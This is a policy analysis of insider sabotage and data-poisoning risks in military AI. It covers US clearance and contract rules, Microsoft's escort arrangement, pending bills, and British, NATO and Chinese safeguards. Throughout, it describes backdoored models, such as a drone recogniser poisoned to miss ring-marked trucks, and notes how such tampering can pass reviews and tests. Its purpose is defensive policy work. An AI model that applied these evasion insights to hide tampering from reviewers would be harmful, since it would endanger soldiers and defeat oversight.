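Contractors with a facility clearance must also run an insider threat programme. A senior employee combines information from the personnel, security and computer departments, arranges training on warning signs and reports concerns to DCSA. The company must monitor what people do on its classified networks. The government set up such programmes in its own agencies after Chelsea Manning's leaks and extended the requirement to contractors in 2016.

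This system is better suited to catching leaks than sabotage. Monitoring software may flag an engineer who copies thousands of classified files at midnight, but a harmful change to a model's training code can look like ordinary work.

### Who falls outside the system

A facility clearance lets a company do classified work but doesn't clear its whole staff. Anthropic received one at the Top Secret level, but that doesn't mean the researchers who trained Claude held personal clearances. Commercial models learn mostly from unclassified data on ordinary corporate or cloud systems, so nobody needs a clearance to choose the data, write the training program or approve the finished weights. Cleared staff typically get involved later, when someone installs the model on a classified network or adapts it to military data, and by then the weights may already contain a backdoor.

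Labelling firms are even further from the system. Some hire large numbers of people in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines to write and rate examples for commercial models. An army would use cleared labellers for classified footage, but it could still start from a general model that uncleared labellers helped train.

Senator Banks acknowledged in his October 2026 letter that the leading AI companies have internal security programmes, according to IANS, but he argued that private industry could not deal with the threat alone. An employer can call a former manager or look for a criminal record, but it can't search the government's intelligence files to find out whether an applicant has met a foreign spy.

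Clearing everyone would close part of this gap but have serious drawbacks. A Top Secret investigation can take many months, while a developer may reorganise a training team several times a year. Non-citizens are also ineligible for an ordinary clearance. The government can give them limited access to classified material, but it does so rarely and only up to Secret.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

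In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, which only American citizens and permanent residents were supposed to handle. Microsoft therefore used Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, to enter the commands. The engineers explained what needed doing and told the escorts which commands to enter.

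Many of the escorts knew far less about computers than the people they supervised. ProPublica found that some were former military personnel with little coding experience, and that one job advertisement offered pay starting at $18 an hour. One escort said the team trusted that the engineers' work wasn't malicious, but that they "really can't tell". A former Microsoft engineer said that if a script labeled as a server fix did something harmful instead, the escort would have no idea.

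Microsoft said that its arrangements met government requirements and that it had other safeguards, including an internal process for approving requests. ProPublica reported no case of tampering. But the wrong person held the clearance, because the government had vetted the escort, who could not have designed an attack, and the engineer who wrote the commands had no clearance. An escort watching someone train the drone's image recogniser would also have struggled to spot sabotage, because deleting labels from ring-marked trucks could look like routine data cleaning.

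Senior officials also seem not to have understood the arrangement. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, told ProPublica that he probably should have known about it. Microsoft had told the Pentagon in a security plan that escorts would supervise staff who lacked clearances, but ProPublica later reported that the plan did not mention that any of those staff were in China. Disclosure rules for AI companies need to account for answers like this, which are accurate but omit the most important fact.

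Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within days of the report. In August Hegseth ordered an outside audit of the programme, and Congress later barred people in China and other adversary countries from access to the Pentagon's cloud systems. The ban removes the most obvious danger, but it doesn't address the risk of unskilled supervisors approving the work of skilled engineers in the United States.

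### What Congress ordered in sections 1512 and 1513

Trump signed the fiscal 2026 NDAA on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Section 1512 requires the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI. The policy must address threats including model tampering, data leaks, prompt injection and jailbreaks, according to *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a summary by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems.

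Section 1513 is narrower and applies more directly to sabotage. In it, Congress told the Pentagon to work with industry and academia on a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for AI. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning and adversarial tampering. It must also be based on risk, so a supplier of targeting software could face stricter demands than a supplier of a tool that drafts leave forms. Apollo Research notes that the framework must include continuous monitoring and procedures for reporting incidents.

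A framework binds a company only once it is in a contract, so Congress told the Pentagon to amend its procurement regulations (DFARS) "or take other similar action" to apply the standards to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. That wording covers cloud companies whose administrators could replace a model file, as well as the developer that trained the model.

Congress also required the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against "slowing down" AI development and deployment. Officials could use this requirement to reject a rule that would delay every release by a month, but also to justify adopting very little. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to lean towards speed because of Hegseth's January memorandum, and they urge Congress to check that it takes tampering seriously in the comparison.

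The policy under section 1512 was due within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The Pentagon also had to send the congressional defence committees a progress report on section 1513 by that date. Basumallik and colleagues list no deadline for the framework or the change to contracts. By late November 2026 there was no public sign of the policy, the framework or a matching contract rule. The progress report could have reached the committees without the public knowing.

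Judging by an earlier program, the contract rule could take years. In 2019 the Pentagon announced its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires contractors to prove that they protect sensitive information, but it did not begin putting the requirement into contracts until November 2025. The section 1513 framework is supposed to build on CMMC, which would save time. However, most CMMC controls are meant to keep information confidential, so a company could satisfy them while letting any of its engineers retrain a model without review.

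Congress set a slower timetable for checking the models themselves. Under section 1533, a Pentagon team has until June 2027 to develop a standard assessment method, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A recognition system that 200 drone operators depend on could fall below that threshold, even though a backdoor in it might cause more deaths than one in a popular office assistant.

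The same law created a committee of senior officials to prepare for more advanced AI. In March 2026 Senator Banks asked it to investigate what sabotage of the most advanced models might look like, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026). The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and as of the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public confirmation that the Pentagon had set it up.

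### Proposals that are not yet law

Members of Congress have proposed several further measures, some for the fiscal 2027 NDAA. Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed the strictest contract rules, in the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the bill would give the Pentagon 180 days to issue rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Those companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they protect their models and who has access to the weights and the training process. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete.

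They would also have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery. They would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model, counted from when they discover that the problem is material. Defence contractors already have to report many cyber incidents within 72 hours, but that duty mainly covers systems that hold defence information. The bill would also cover the commercial systems where developers train their models.

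Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill on her own in June, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which is unusually specific about tampering. It would give suppliers 72 hours to report poisoned training data, altered model snapshots, changed standing instructions, or a foreign adversary's attempts to gain access through compromised staff, and seven days to report a backdoor.

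The two deadlines could be awkward to apply. A company that finds its recogniser ignoring ring-marked trucks has found a backdoor, but it may need weeks to establish that somebody poisoned the data. Under the bill, the company would first report whatever it knew and add details later, which is sensible because other users may need to switch the model off before anyone knows the cause. The Pentagon would pass each report to the National Security Agency's AI security centre, Cyber Command and others, and would notify Congress within seven days.

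Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas proposed a much milder measure in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The Pentagon would issue guidance on insider threats within 180 days and finish an assessment of the risk within a year. The guidance would identify which roles and systems need extra protection and recommend how to vet staff, control access and detect unusual activity. Under the amendment, no contractor would have to adopt any of it.

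His amendment would cover contractors of any size, including small labelling firms that the $100 million threshold would exclude. It would also have the Pentagon write its advice six months before completing the assessment, though officials would then have to revise it. Such advice could help a company that wants to improve its security but doesn't know where to start, although companies that find security inconvenient could ignore it.

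A House subcommittee included an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme as section 1501 of its text of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Basumallik and colleagues describe the reporting provisions in the House and Senate versions as applying within the Pentagon. If a soldier reported that a recogniser was missing trucks in one brigade, the report could prompt checks in others. Such reporting would help most with visible failures. The Pentagon would not learn through it of a suspicious change that an engineer had noticed at the supplier.

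Banks's October letter has no legal force. He asked Hegseth and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, to find out how AI companies guard against spies, which assets they consider most sensitive and how they control employees' access. He also wanted the Pentagon to identify gaps in the companies' programmes and brief Senate staff on which of its offices are responsible and what money or staff those offices need. The answers would help in writing a binding rule. Banks and Senator Adam Schiff have separately filed an amendment on collaboration against AI security threats, which appears in the Congressional Record.

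Congress was still negotiating the final version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on 28 November, according to Huber (2026) in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*. Williams (2026) reports in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate had not passed its own because Democrats objected to the level of spending and the conflict with Iran. Committee staff began reconciling the two texts in September, and a vote was unlikely before December, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

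The final law could contain all, some or none of these proposals. Banks has worked on NDAA language that would require government AI contractors to report potential insider threats, according to Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, but it is unclear how closely this language matches his separate bill. Any bill not passed before Congress's term ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help Gillibrand's proposals more than Jackson's.

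### Foreign-born researchers and the China Initiative

Strict vetting could deprive American developers of many of their best people. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied leading AI researchers in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of the Chinese graduates will since have become American citizens, but a rule that only cleared citizens may train a model for the Pentagon would still exclude a large part of the field. Developers might respond by giving the military an older model maintained by a small cleared team, or by declining the work.

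Researchers who leave can also strengthen a rival. A Chinese engineer whom an American company turns away still knows how to train a model and may join a Chinese competitor.

American law makes it risky for a company to act on nationality alone. Employers generally may not discriminate by national origin, and they may not reject many lawful immigrants for lacking citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it. A contract clause could therefore allow a citizenship requirement that a company could not safely impose on its own. This is a reason to write such clauses narrowly, for example to cover only the few people who can release a model to a classified network.

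The Justice Department's China Initiative shows how a search for spies can go wrong. It began in 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade-secret theft, but prosecutors increasingly charged academics with failing to disclose links to Chinese institutions. MIT Technology Review analysed 77 cases in December 2021 and found that only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted by then. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT.

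The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said it had fed a harmful perception that prosecutors treated people with ties to China differently. Yu Xie and colleagues later surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 61% had thought about leaving the country.

Chinese espionage is real, and some of the cases ended in convictions for stealing trade secrets. But investigators can also spend years on paperwork offences by people who pose little threat. At an AI company, similar suspicion could also deter employees from reporting threats against their relatives in China.

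Banks and Grassley asked companies about coercion by the Chinese government, which is a legitimate concern. A company can address it by asking everyone in a sensitive role about outside pressure, conflicts of interest and undisclosed employment. It can then offer help to people who come forward, perhaps by temporarily moving them to work where they can't change a model. This policy would also cover people vulnerable to other kinds of pressure, such as an American-born engineer with gambling debts.

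### Self-reporting and small firms

The Banks–Gillibrand bill would depend heavily on what companies choose to look for and admit. If an engineer successfully hides a backdoor, the company has nothing to report, because the 72-hour reporting period begins only when it discovers the incident. A dishonest executive could also approve a false certification.

Honest companies also have reasons to hesitate before reporting every anomaly. Doing so might alarm their biggest customer, and Anthropic's exclusion may have made suppliers warier of being frank. Banks and Gillibrand would require companies to report suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones, which makes it harder to use uncertainty as an excuse for not reporting. Companies would probably report more readily if the Pentagon promised not to punish prompt reports made in good faith.

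A signed certification still gives the government some leverage, because a company that knowingly lies about its security can face a fraud lawsuit, and an employee who knows the truth can bring one on the government's behalf. Regular disclosures also give auditors something to check. If a company certifies that 30 people can alter its training program and the access logs show 140, auditors can tell that something is wrong without finding a backdoor. Without access to those logs, the Pentagon would be relying on the kind of description Microsoft gave of its escorts.

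The same duties would be harder on small firms. In its 2024 rule on CMMC, the Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment at the middle level would cost a small firm about $105,000 every three years and a larger one about $118,000, though the larger firm's revenue may be hundreds of times higher. Neither figure includes the cost of meeting the standards. When the Senate committee approved an AI security framework in July 2025, it also asked for a report on how small businesses were coping with CMMC, according to *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement* (Friedman, 2025).

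The $100 million threshold would spare small firms this expense, but an attacker could try to get in through one of them. A company with a $5 million contract to label drone footage can omit boxes as effectively as a large one. The Pentagon could make large contractors responsible for a few basic controls at their subcontractors, such as individual logins, a record of who labelled each picture and checks on a random sample. These would cost much less than full certification and reduce the risk of tampering more directly.

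### Vetting compared with limits on access

Even good vetting can't screen out someone who becomes disloyal later. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed two polygraph tests while he was spying, and he bought a $540,000 house with cash. Continuous financial checks would be more likely to notice such a purchase today. They would be less useful against an engineer who changes sides out of anger or conviction and takes no money.

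Officials also have to act on what they notice. Jack Teixeira, the airman who leaked classified documents online, held a Top Secret clearance. Supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need and told him to stop, but he kept his access. The Air Force later found that some people in his unit had deliberately not reported everything they knew, a failure that more background checks would not have fixed.

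Narrow access and two-person approval work regardless of an insider's motive, even if that motive has changed. The earlier example of a supplier where 300 people can alter a model, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to sabotage it in a given year, allows a rough comparison. Suppose vetting removes half of the would-be saboteurs, a second engineer stops four in five harmful changes, and any attempt these measures miss succeeds.

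| Measures in place | Chance of successful sabotage in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Vetting alone | 1.5% |
| Two-person approval alone | 0.6% |
| Access for 30 people instead of 300 | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.03% |

These success rates are invented, but they show that vetting would have to remove nine in ten would-be saboteurs to match the effect of cutting access from 300 people to 30. There is little reason to think background checks do that well, given how many known insiders passed them. The bottom row is probably too optimistic, because the measures don't work independently. An insider clever enough to pass vetting may also be good at writing changes that a reviewer will accept.

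Two-person approval can fail the same way Microsoft's escorts did. The second person has to understand the change, have time to read it and be free to refuse it. A company could set aside time for reviews, assign reviewers at random so that an insider can't choose a friend, and occasionally submit a harmless fake attack to see whether anyone objects. A five-person firm may have only one engineer who understands the training program, in which case it would need help from its customer or a larger contractor.

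Restricting access slows research, because engineers often need to try changes quickly. A developer could leave experiments fairly open and restrict only the training runs and files that will become a released model. Experimental work would then have to pass through a controlled process before it entered those runs or files. Vetting makes the most sense for the few people who control that process. Most large developers could thoroughly investigate 30 people, and doing so wouldn't require excluding every foreign-born researcher.

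Companies increasingly let AI agents write code and change files, and RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* argues for extending insider-risk rules to these agents.

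## How Britain, NATO and China treat the risk

Britain and most other NATO members depend on American companies for the most advanced models, and they can't vet the people who train those models. China has its own developers but also worries about poisoned data. The British defence ministry has published detailed rules, and NATO has agreed principles that its members apply for themselves. China's armed forces have published very little about how they check models.

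### Who approves a British system

The main British rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). They apply from early research until a system leaves service. They cover image recognisers and planning tools, but not office software such as Microsoft's Copilot when the risk from its output is low.

Project teams give each use of AI a risk rating, which combines the likelihood and severity of harm. The rating determines who must approve that use.

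| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The part of the ministry responsible for the project, such as the Army |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |

The ministry bases the rating on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. This makes the rating weak against tampering. A team might first rate the risk from the drone's recogniser as severe, because a missed vehicle could get soldiers killed, and then lower it to moderate because the supplier has tested the recogniser thoroughly. If those tests can't reveal the ring, the rating is too low, and the Army could approve a system that should have gone to the top of the ministry.

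The team would also have to show that the recogniser works in all its intended conditions, including unusual cases, and behaves safely outside them. A separate team must verify it on data kept apart from the training data. After an update, testers must recheck old behaviours as well as new ones. If too much uncertainty remains for a particular use, the ministry forbids AI for that use. These checks, like other performance tests, would probably miss the ring.

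### British rules on data and suppliers

The ministry names data poisoning as a security risk and requires teams to analyse it as early as practicable. Teams must document the provenance of all training and test data, including data from other companies, partly to ensure that it "does not contain adversarially introduced vulnerabilities". An army could probably meet this standard for 20,000 of its own drone pictures, but no supplier could fully meet it for a language model trained on much of the public internet.

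Britain's Ministry of Defence requires suppliers that use outside software or data to give "compelling arguments" for why confidence in the result should not suffer. Teams that can't comply with a rule may adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk. The ministry describes JSP 936 as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

Models from outside suppliers must meet the same standard of confidence as those Britain's Ministry of Defence builds itself. A senior officer for responsible AI must also be satisfied that a foreign model complies with British policy, even if Britain then trains it further. But the ministry only recommends considering contract terms that give access to a supplier's data and algorithms. Without this access, a team may have to rely on black-box tests. The Defence AI Centre has since published a practitioner's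 handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of the evidence suppliers will need.

The government's wider AI cyber security code, published in January 2025, sets out 13 voluntary principles. Developers should secure their supply chains and record where they obtained public training data, since poisoned data may be discovered only after training, if at all. They should also release checksums so customers can confirm they have the genuine model. Under JSP 936, defence teams must consider such standards even when they are optional. A supplier has to follow the code only if a contract requires it.

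JSP 936 doesn't set out personnel checks, and the public version omits direct references to internal policies that might. Contractors come under the government's general vetting system. Staff normally start with a basic check of identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. Regular access to Secret material requires a Security Check, which adds checks of financial records and MI5's files. Top Secret access requires Developed Vetting, which includes a detailed interview. Companies that keep classified material on their own premises need a facility clearance. As in the United States, these checks depend mainly on access to secrets, so the people who train a commercial model may need none of them.

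### What NATO asks of its members

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021, with six principles of responsible use. Under the reliability principle, AI applications should have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and members should test each application's safety, security and robustness within those uses throughout its life. Under the governability principle, people must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences and switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

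The reliability principle suits a drone's recogniser better than a general language model, which staff may use for thousands of purposes. Governability depends on someone noticing that the system has gone wrong, but an operator who sees no box around a ring-marked truck has no reason to switch the recogniser off.

Høyheim and colleagues connect their backdoor detector to the reliability principle. They point out that good labelled data is scarce, so a military security team may have to train on open datasets, which an attacker could have poisoned.

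In NATO's 2021 strategy, members agreed that they must strive to protect their use of AI from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage". They also said they should develop security certification for AI, including tailored audits. In its revised 2024 strategy, NATO aimed to establish the main elements of an alliance-wide testing system, using a network of affiliated test centres. It acknowledged that it still needed to better understand which skilled testers and certification bodies were available.

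NATO said in *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (Allied Command Transformation, 2023) that the standard would be ready by the end of that year, but in November 2024 the British ministry described it as still in development. The toolkits from NATO's AI review board are optional for members. The principles are political commitments, and NATO can't stop a member from fielding a model that falls short of them.

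### When allies share data and models

NATO has common rules for protecting classified information, including access controls and security training, according to MRU (2026), a Lithuanian university. But each member vets its own people, using different criteria, and the others generally accept the result. A French engineer who had lived in London for six years could be eligible for a British Security Check, although some posts have nationality limits. The same engineer would not be eligible for an ordinary American clearance. Neither approach is obviously safer, but an ally that receives the engineer's model may not know which country's criteria the engineer met.

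NATO is planning an Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem, and its revised AI strategy calls for growing interoperability among all its members' AI systems. Both could improve military models, because a recogniser trained on pictures from Norway, Turkey and Poland should cope with more kinds of terrain. They would also give a saboteur more opportunities to tamper with those models. Suppose a labeller in one country deliberately draws no boxes around trucks marked with a ring, and a second country trains a recogniser on the pooled pictures, signs it and sends it to a third. The recogniser will pass the third country's signature check even though it learned from the sabotaged labels.

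Suppose all 32 NATO members contribute pictures and each has a 1% chance of passing on a poisoned batch. The chance that at least one does so is about 28%. If 31 members cut their chance to 0.1% through better checks, but the last had a 5% chance, the overall chance would still be about 8%. Nearly two-thirds of that risk would come from the one weak member. Judging by the 250-document experiment, adding more clean pictures from the others might not help much.

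Allies could reduce this risk by checking each member's data against the others'. For each member, they could train a recogniser without that member's pictures, run it on those pictures and investigate any truck it found that had no box drawn around it. Training a model for each member would be practical for a small recogniser but not for a large language model. The check would also miss a trigger that several members had copied from the same poisoned source.

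Provenance records would help allies trace a bad batch, but members may be reluctant to share them. A record of where and how a drone took a picture could reveal a secret flight or the camera's quality. As a compromise, each batch could carry a code that only the contributing country could interpret. Other members could then remove a bad batch without learning its origin, although they would need that country's help to investigate.

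NATO's reliability principle allows for either alliance or national certification, so one country may end up relying on another's tests and approval. In Britain, a foreign model still needs a British statement of assurance. This requirement protects against a weak foreign review only if British inspectors get enough access to do more than read the foreign paperwork.

Allies can also share a weakness without exchanging any data, because they buy from the same companies. *Wary of Washington, Europe frets it will be left behind* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that NATO agreed to adopt Palantir's AI after just six months of negotiations. In November 2026, OpenAI said NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month through the company's work with the alliance's communications agency, according to *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* (Yeni Şafak). A backdoor in a model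 used in either company's systems could affect several armed forces at once, however carefully each force vets its own staff.

American export controls may limit how closely allies can inspect such models. According to IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons*, the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. The British ministry tells its teams to consider export limits on data and models, but it can't make another government lift them.

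The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study done with the office of NATO's chief scientist, recommends a common code of conduct for dealing with AI companies. The code would address the formation of an exclusive group of suppliers. The study's recommendations are not NATO policy. It also warns that growing complexity makes foreign interference hard to distinguish from ordinary failure.

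### China's official warnings

China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, warned about contaminated training data in August 2025. It said that harmful outputs can rise by 11.2% when 0.01% of the training text is false (reported in Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*). The ministry attributed the figure to unnamed research. The most likely source is a study of medical language models by Alber and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, which found an effect of about that size using false claims about vaccines.

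The ministry's figure could mean a relative increase of 11.2% or an increase of 11.2 percentage points. If a fifth of a model's answers were already harmful, the first would bring the share to about 22% and the second to about 31%. The figure also concerns general misinformation, so it doesn't measure how easily an enemy could plant a backdoor. The 0.01% share is about 60 times the share of poisoned text that made the largest model write gibberish in the 250-document experiment.

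The ministry used "pollution" to cover deliberate poisoning, biased viewpoints and false AI-generated text that later models learn from. It called for stricter supervision of data sources, risk assessments and systematic data cleaning. The Vientiane Times (2025) adds that China classifies and grades AI data under its existing security and privacy laws.

Zou also quotes two Chinese academics, whose claims are separate from the ministry's. Zhang Xi, of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, included national defence among the fields at risk. He said Chinese text makes up only 1.3% of the world's large-model datasets, which pushes developers towards machine-translated or synthetic material. He also counted material contrary to "core socialist values" as poisoning, a political test that has little to do with whether a model correctly recognises objects such as trucks. Shen Yang,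 of Tsinghua University, thought attempts to manipulate AI were usually isolated acts rather than conspiracies.

China's civilian rules offer limited protection against small amounts of poisoned data. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers of public AI services should check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and accept the data if at least 96% pass. If 0.01% of the items were poisoned, the sample would have about a one-in-three chance of including any, and a few failures wouldn't be enough to reject the data. The standard mainly targets illegal and politically unacceptable content. The rules behind it cover services for the public, so they wouldn't apply to a model built only for the armed forces.

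Chinese officials have raised similar fears about foreign hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence. Unlike a backdoor in a model's weights, a hidden function in a chip would remain after the model was replaced.

### What analysts infer about the Chinese military

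China's official statements about military AI are general. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, the government said countries should make military AI safer, more reliable and more controllable, and keep weapons under human control. The paper resembles NATO's principles and is equally vague about how to detect tampering.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese-language articles by defence experts. Many of the experts doubted that China's armed forces had enough good data to train military models, or that commanders could trust the results. They also worried about cyberattacks and about China's weakness in some advanced components, including sensors. These writers may exaggerate problems to win funding, and their articles are not military orders.

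Procurement records show more about who supplies the models. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou analysed more than 2,800 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies remained important, but about three-quarters of the organisations that won at least two contracts were newer kinds of supplier without state ownership ties. Private companies that handle classified weapons work need a state secrecy qualification, roughly comparable to an American facility clearance. The notices don't show whether the buyers examine training data or look for backdoors, and secret contracts may follow different rules.

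Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen Chinese military tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek's models. If Chinese units use these models, they share some of the US military's exposure to poisoned web text. Foreign intelligence services can study DeepSeek's public weights for weaknesses, though Chinese military engineers can inspect the weights too and may retrain the models before use.

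### Comparison with the United States, and the lack of evidence

Britain, NATO and China share the American concern about where data comes from, and all rely at least partly on private developers. The British ministry tells staff to embrace AI "at pace", and NATO wants to use generative AI "as soon as possible" where it is suitable.

Britain differs most from Hegseth's approach in requiring teams to justify high-risk systems to senior officials, whereas an American unit can ask a board to waive a check that blocks its work. This difference is smaller in practice because British teams can adapt rules they cannot meet. JSP 936 has no equivalent of the American ban on Chinese models. China's preference for domestic technology is closer to that ban and offers no better protection against insiders or poisoned web data.

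None of the three has published evidence that its approach prevents or detects tampering. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2025 on how it was putting its AI rules into practice. By then each major part of the ministry had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the UK Defence Journal. The appointments satisfy one of the ministry's own rules, but they are not evidence that anyone has caught a poisoned model. The risk assessment toolkit in Part 2 of *JSP 936* is not public, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well the ratings work.

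The United States has published results from TrojAI, but those measure detection software, and it has no comparable results for its vetting or contract rules. NATO's test centres could help fill this gap by planting harmless backdoors for several members' reviewers to find. The centres might reasonably keep the detailed results secret, because an attacker could learn from them which backdoors the reviewers missed.

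## What delay costs and what review buys

Tomer Atzili, who leads frontier AI work in the US Navy's information office, says the Pentagon has traditionally focused on the "risk of action" and given less attention to the "risk of inaction", according to MeriTalk (2026). A defence ministry that holds a model back for three months to review it loses the use of the model for that time. If it skips the review, it may deploy a backdoored model. The two losses can be compared in one calculation, although several of the numbers are guesses.

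### A worked comparison

Let *p* be the chance that someone has tampered with a model, *s* the share of tampering that reviewers would find, and *L* the loss if the armed forces use a tampered model. Let *V* be the value of having the model in service for a month, and *d* the number of months that review adds before fielding. Review is worth the wait when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *V* × *d*.

The left side is the average loss that review prevents, and the right side is the cost of waiting.

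In an invented example, *p* is 0.5%, *L* is 1,000 and *V* is 1, so one loss would cancel out more than 80 years of a clean model's help. If reviewers find 40% of tampering, they prevent an average loss of 0.005 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 2. A three-month review gives up 3 in help from the model, so the army would do better to field the model without review. If reviewers find 80%, the benefit rises to 4 and the review is worthwhile. The 40% review would also be worthwhile if it took less than two months.

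The answer is sensitive to small changes. If the chance of tampering is 1% instead of 0.5%, the weaker review also has a benefit of 4, and nobody can currently tell those two chances apart.

False alarms add to the average delay. If reviewers wrongly flag 10% of clean models and need six months to clear each one, the average delay rises by about 0.6 months to 3.6 months, which the 80% detection rate still justifies. If they wrongly flag 20%, the delay is about 4.2 months and the review is no longer worthwhile. Reviewers who lower their threshold for suspicion to catch more backdoors may therefore make the review less worthwhile overall.

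Suppose ten units use the same model. If the monthly value and the possible loss are both ten times as large, the comparison doesn't change: the 40% review prevents a loss of 20, but the delay gives up 30 in value. But ten units failing on the same day may be worse than ten separate failures, because no unit can call on a neighbour for help. If that doubles the total loss to 20,000, the same review prevents a loss of 40, which is more than the value given up by waiting.

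*V* is only what a model adds to the tools a unit already has. The first model in a headquarters may add a lot, while this month's release may add little to last month's, so the unit loses little by waiting for it. Units lose more by waiting in wartime. If *V* tripled, a three-month review would give up 9, and even perfect detection would prevent a loss of only 5. This is a reason to finish reviews in peacetime, although soldiers then lose some months of practice with the model.

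### How long approval takes

The delay, *d*, should be the easiest of these quantities to measure, but Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, found no benchmark in public or internal government records for the typical time to get an authorization to operate (ATO). Programme managers also count the delay from the award of a contract, while the officials who grant ATOs count it from the day they receive a complete file. A cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects found times of up to 36 months. Courtney puts the usual time at three to six months or longer.

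Much of that wait is spent on administration rather than on examining software. Carroll describes a hypothetical manager who wants to field a commercial drone swarm. The manager spends months finding an official with the authority and time to approve it, then weeks or months getting access to the portals that hold the official's requirements. The assessment takes about a month. The file then waits in a queue for months and comes back because a document is missing. The firm's survey partly supports this account, since more than half of its projects lost time waiting for logins or portal access. The Pentagon could therefore shorten *d* considerably without giving reviewers less time.

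The assessment may also do little to find tampering. According to MeriTalk, Daniel Corbin, a Marine Corps technical director, said his team was treating AI like traditional IT during security certification, even though concerns about model manipulation persist. Carroll adds that judging a model's training data takes entirely different skills from completing an ATO file. The assessment may therefore detect almost no backdoors, so an army can't count the three months spent on paperwork as time spent looking for them.

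Launch dates offer another rough measure. In June 2026, Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported the Pentagon and OpenAI's planned date in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*. ChatGPT launched on 31 August. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, says the launch followed months of security testing. It was about two months late, but the dates don't show how much of that time the testing took.

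These delays matter most for software that is otherwise ready. GAO found that 79 major weapon programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, and said in its latest assessment that the average will probably rise. Reviewers could spend three months on a recogniser for a new aircraft without delaying the aircraft. Review may not delay planning tools either, because reviewers could examine the model while staff collected the data. In case studies of ammunition resupply and air tasking, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the main obstacle was getting access to data, much of it in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

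Better figures on approval times may come from section 1521 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which requires department-wide deadlines for ATOs, an appeal process for delayed ones, written reasons for delays and regular reports to Congress. Carroll thinks this begins to correct an imbalance, because approving officials answer for security breaches but not for the harm delay causes. The requirements could also lead officials to approve a model they haven't properly examined, unless the reports show what they tested as well as how long they took.

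### What military AI has delivered so far

The best-known evidence for a high *V* comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that the corps used the Maven Smart System in exercises to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps used about 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000. Probasco's team relied on interviews and attended one development exercise.

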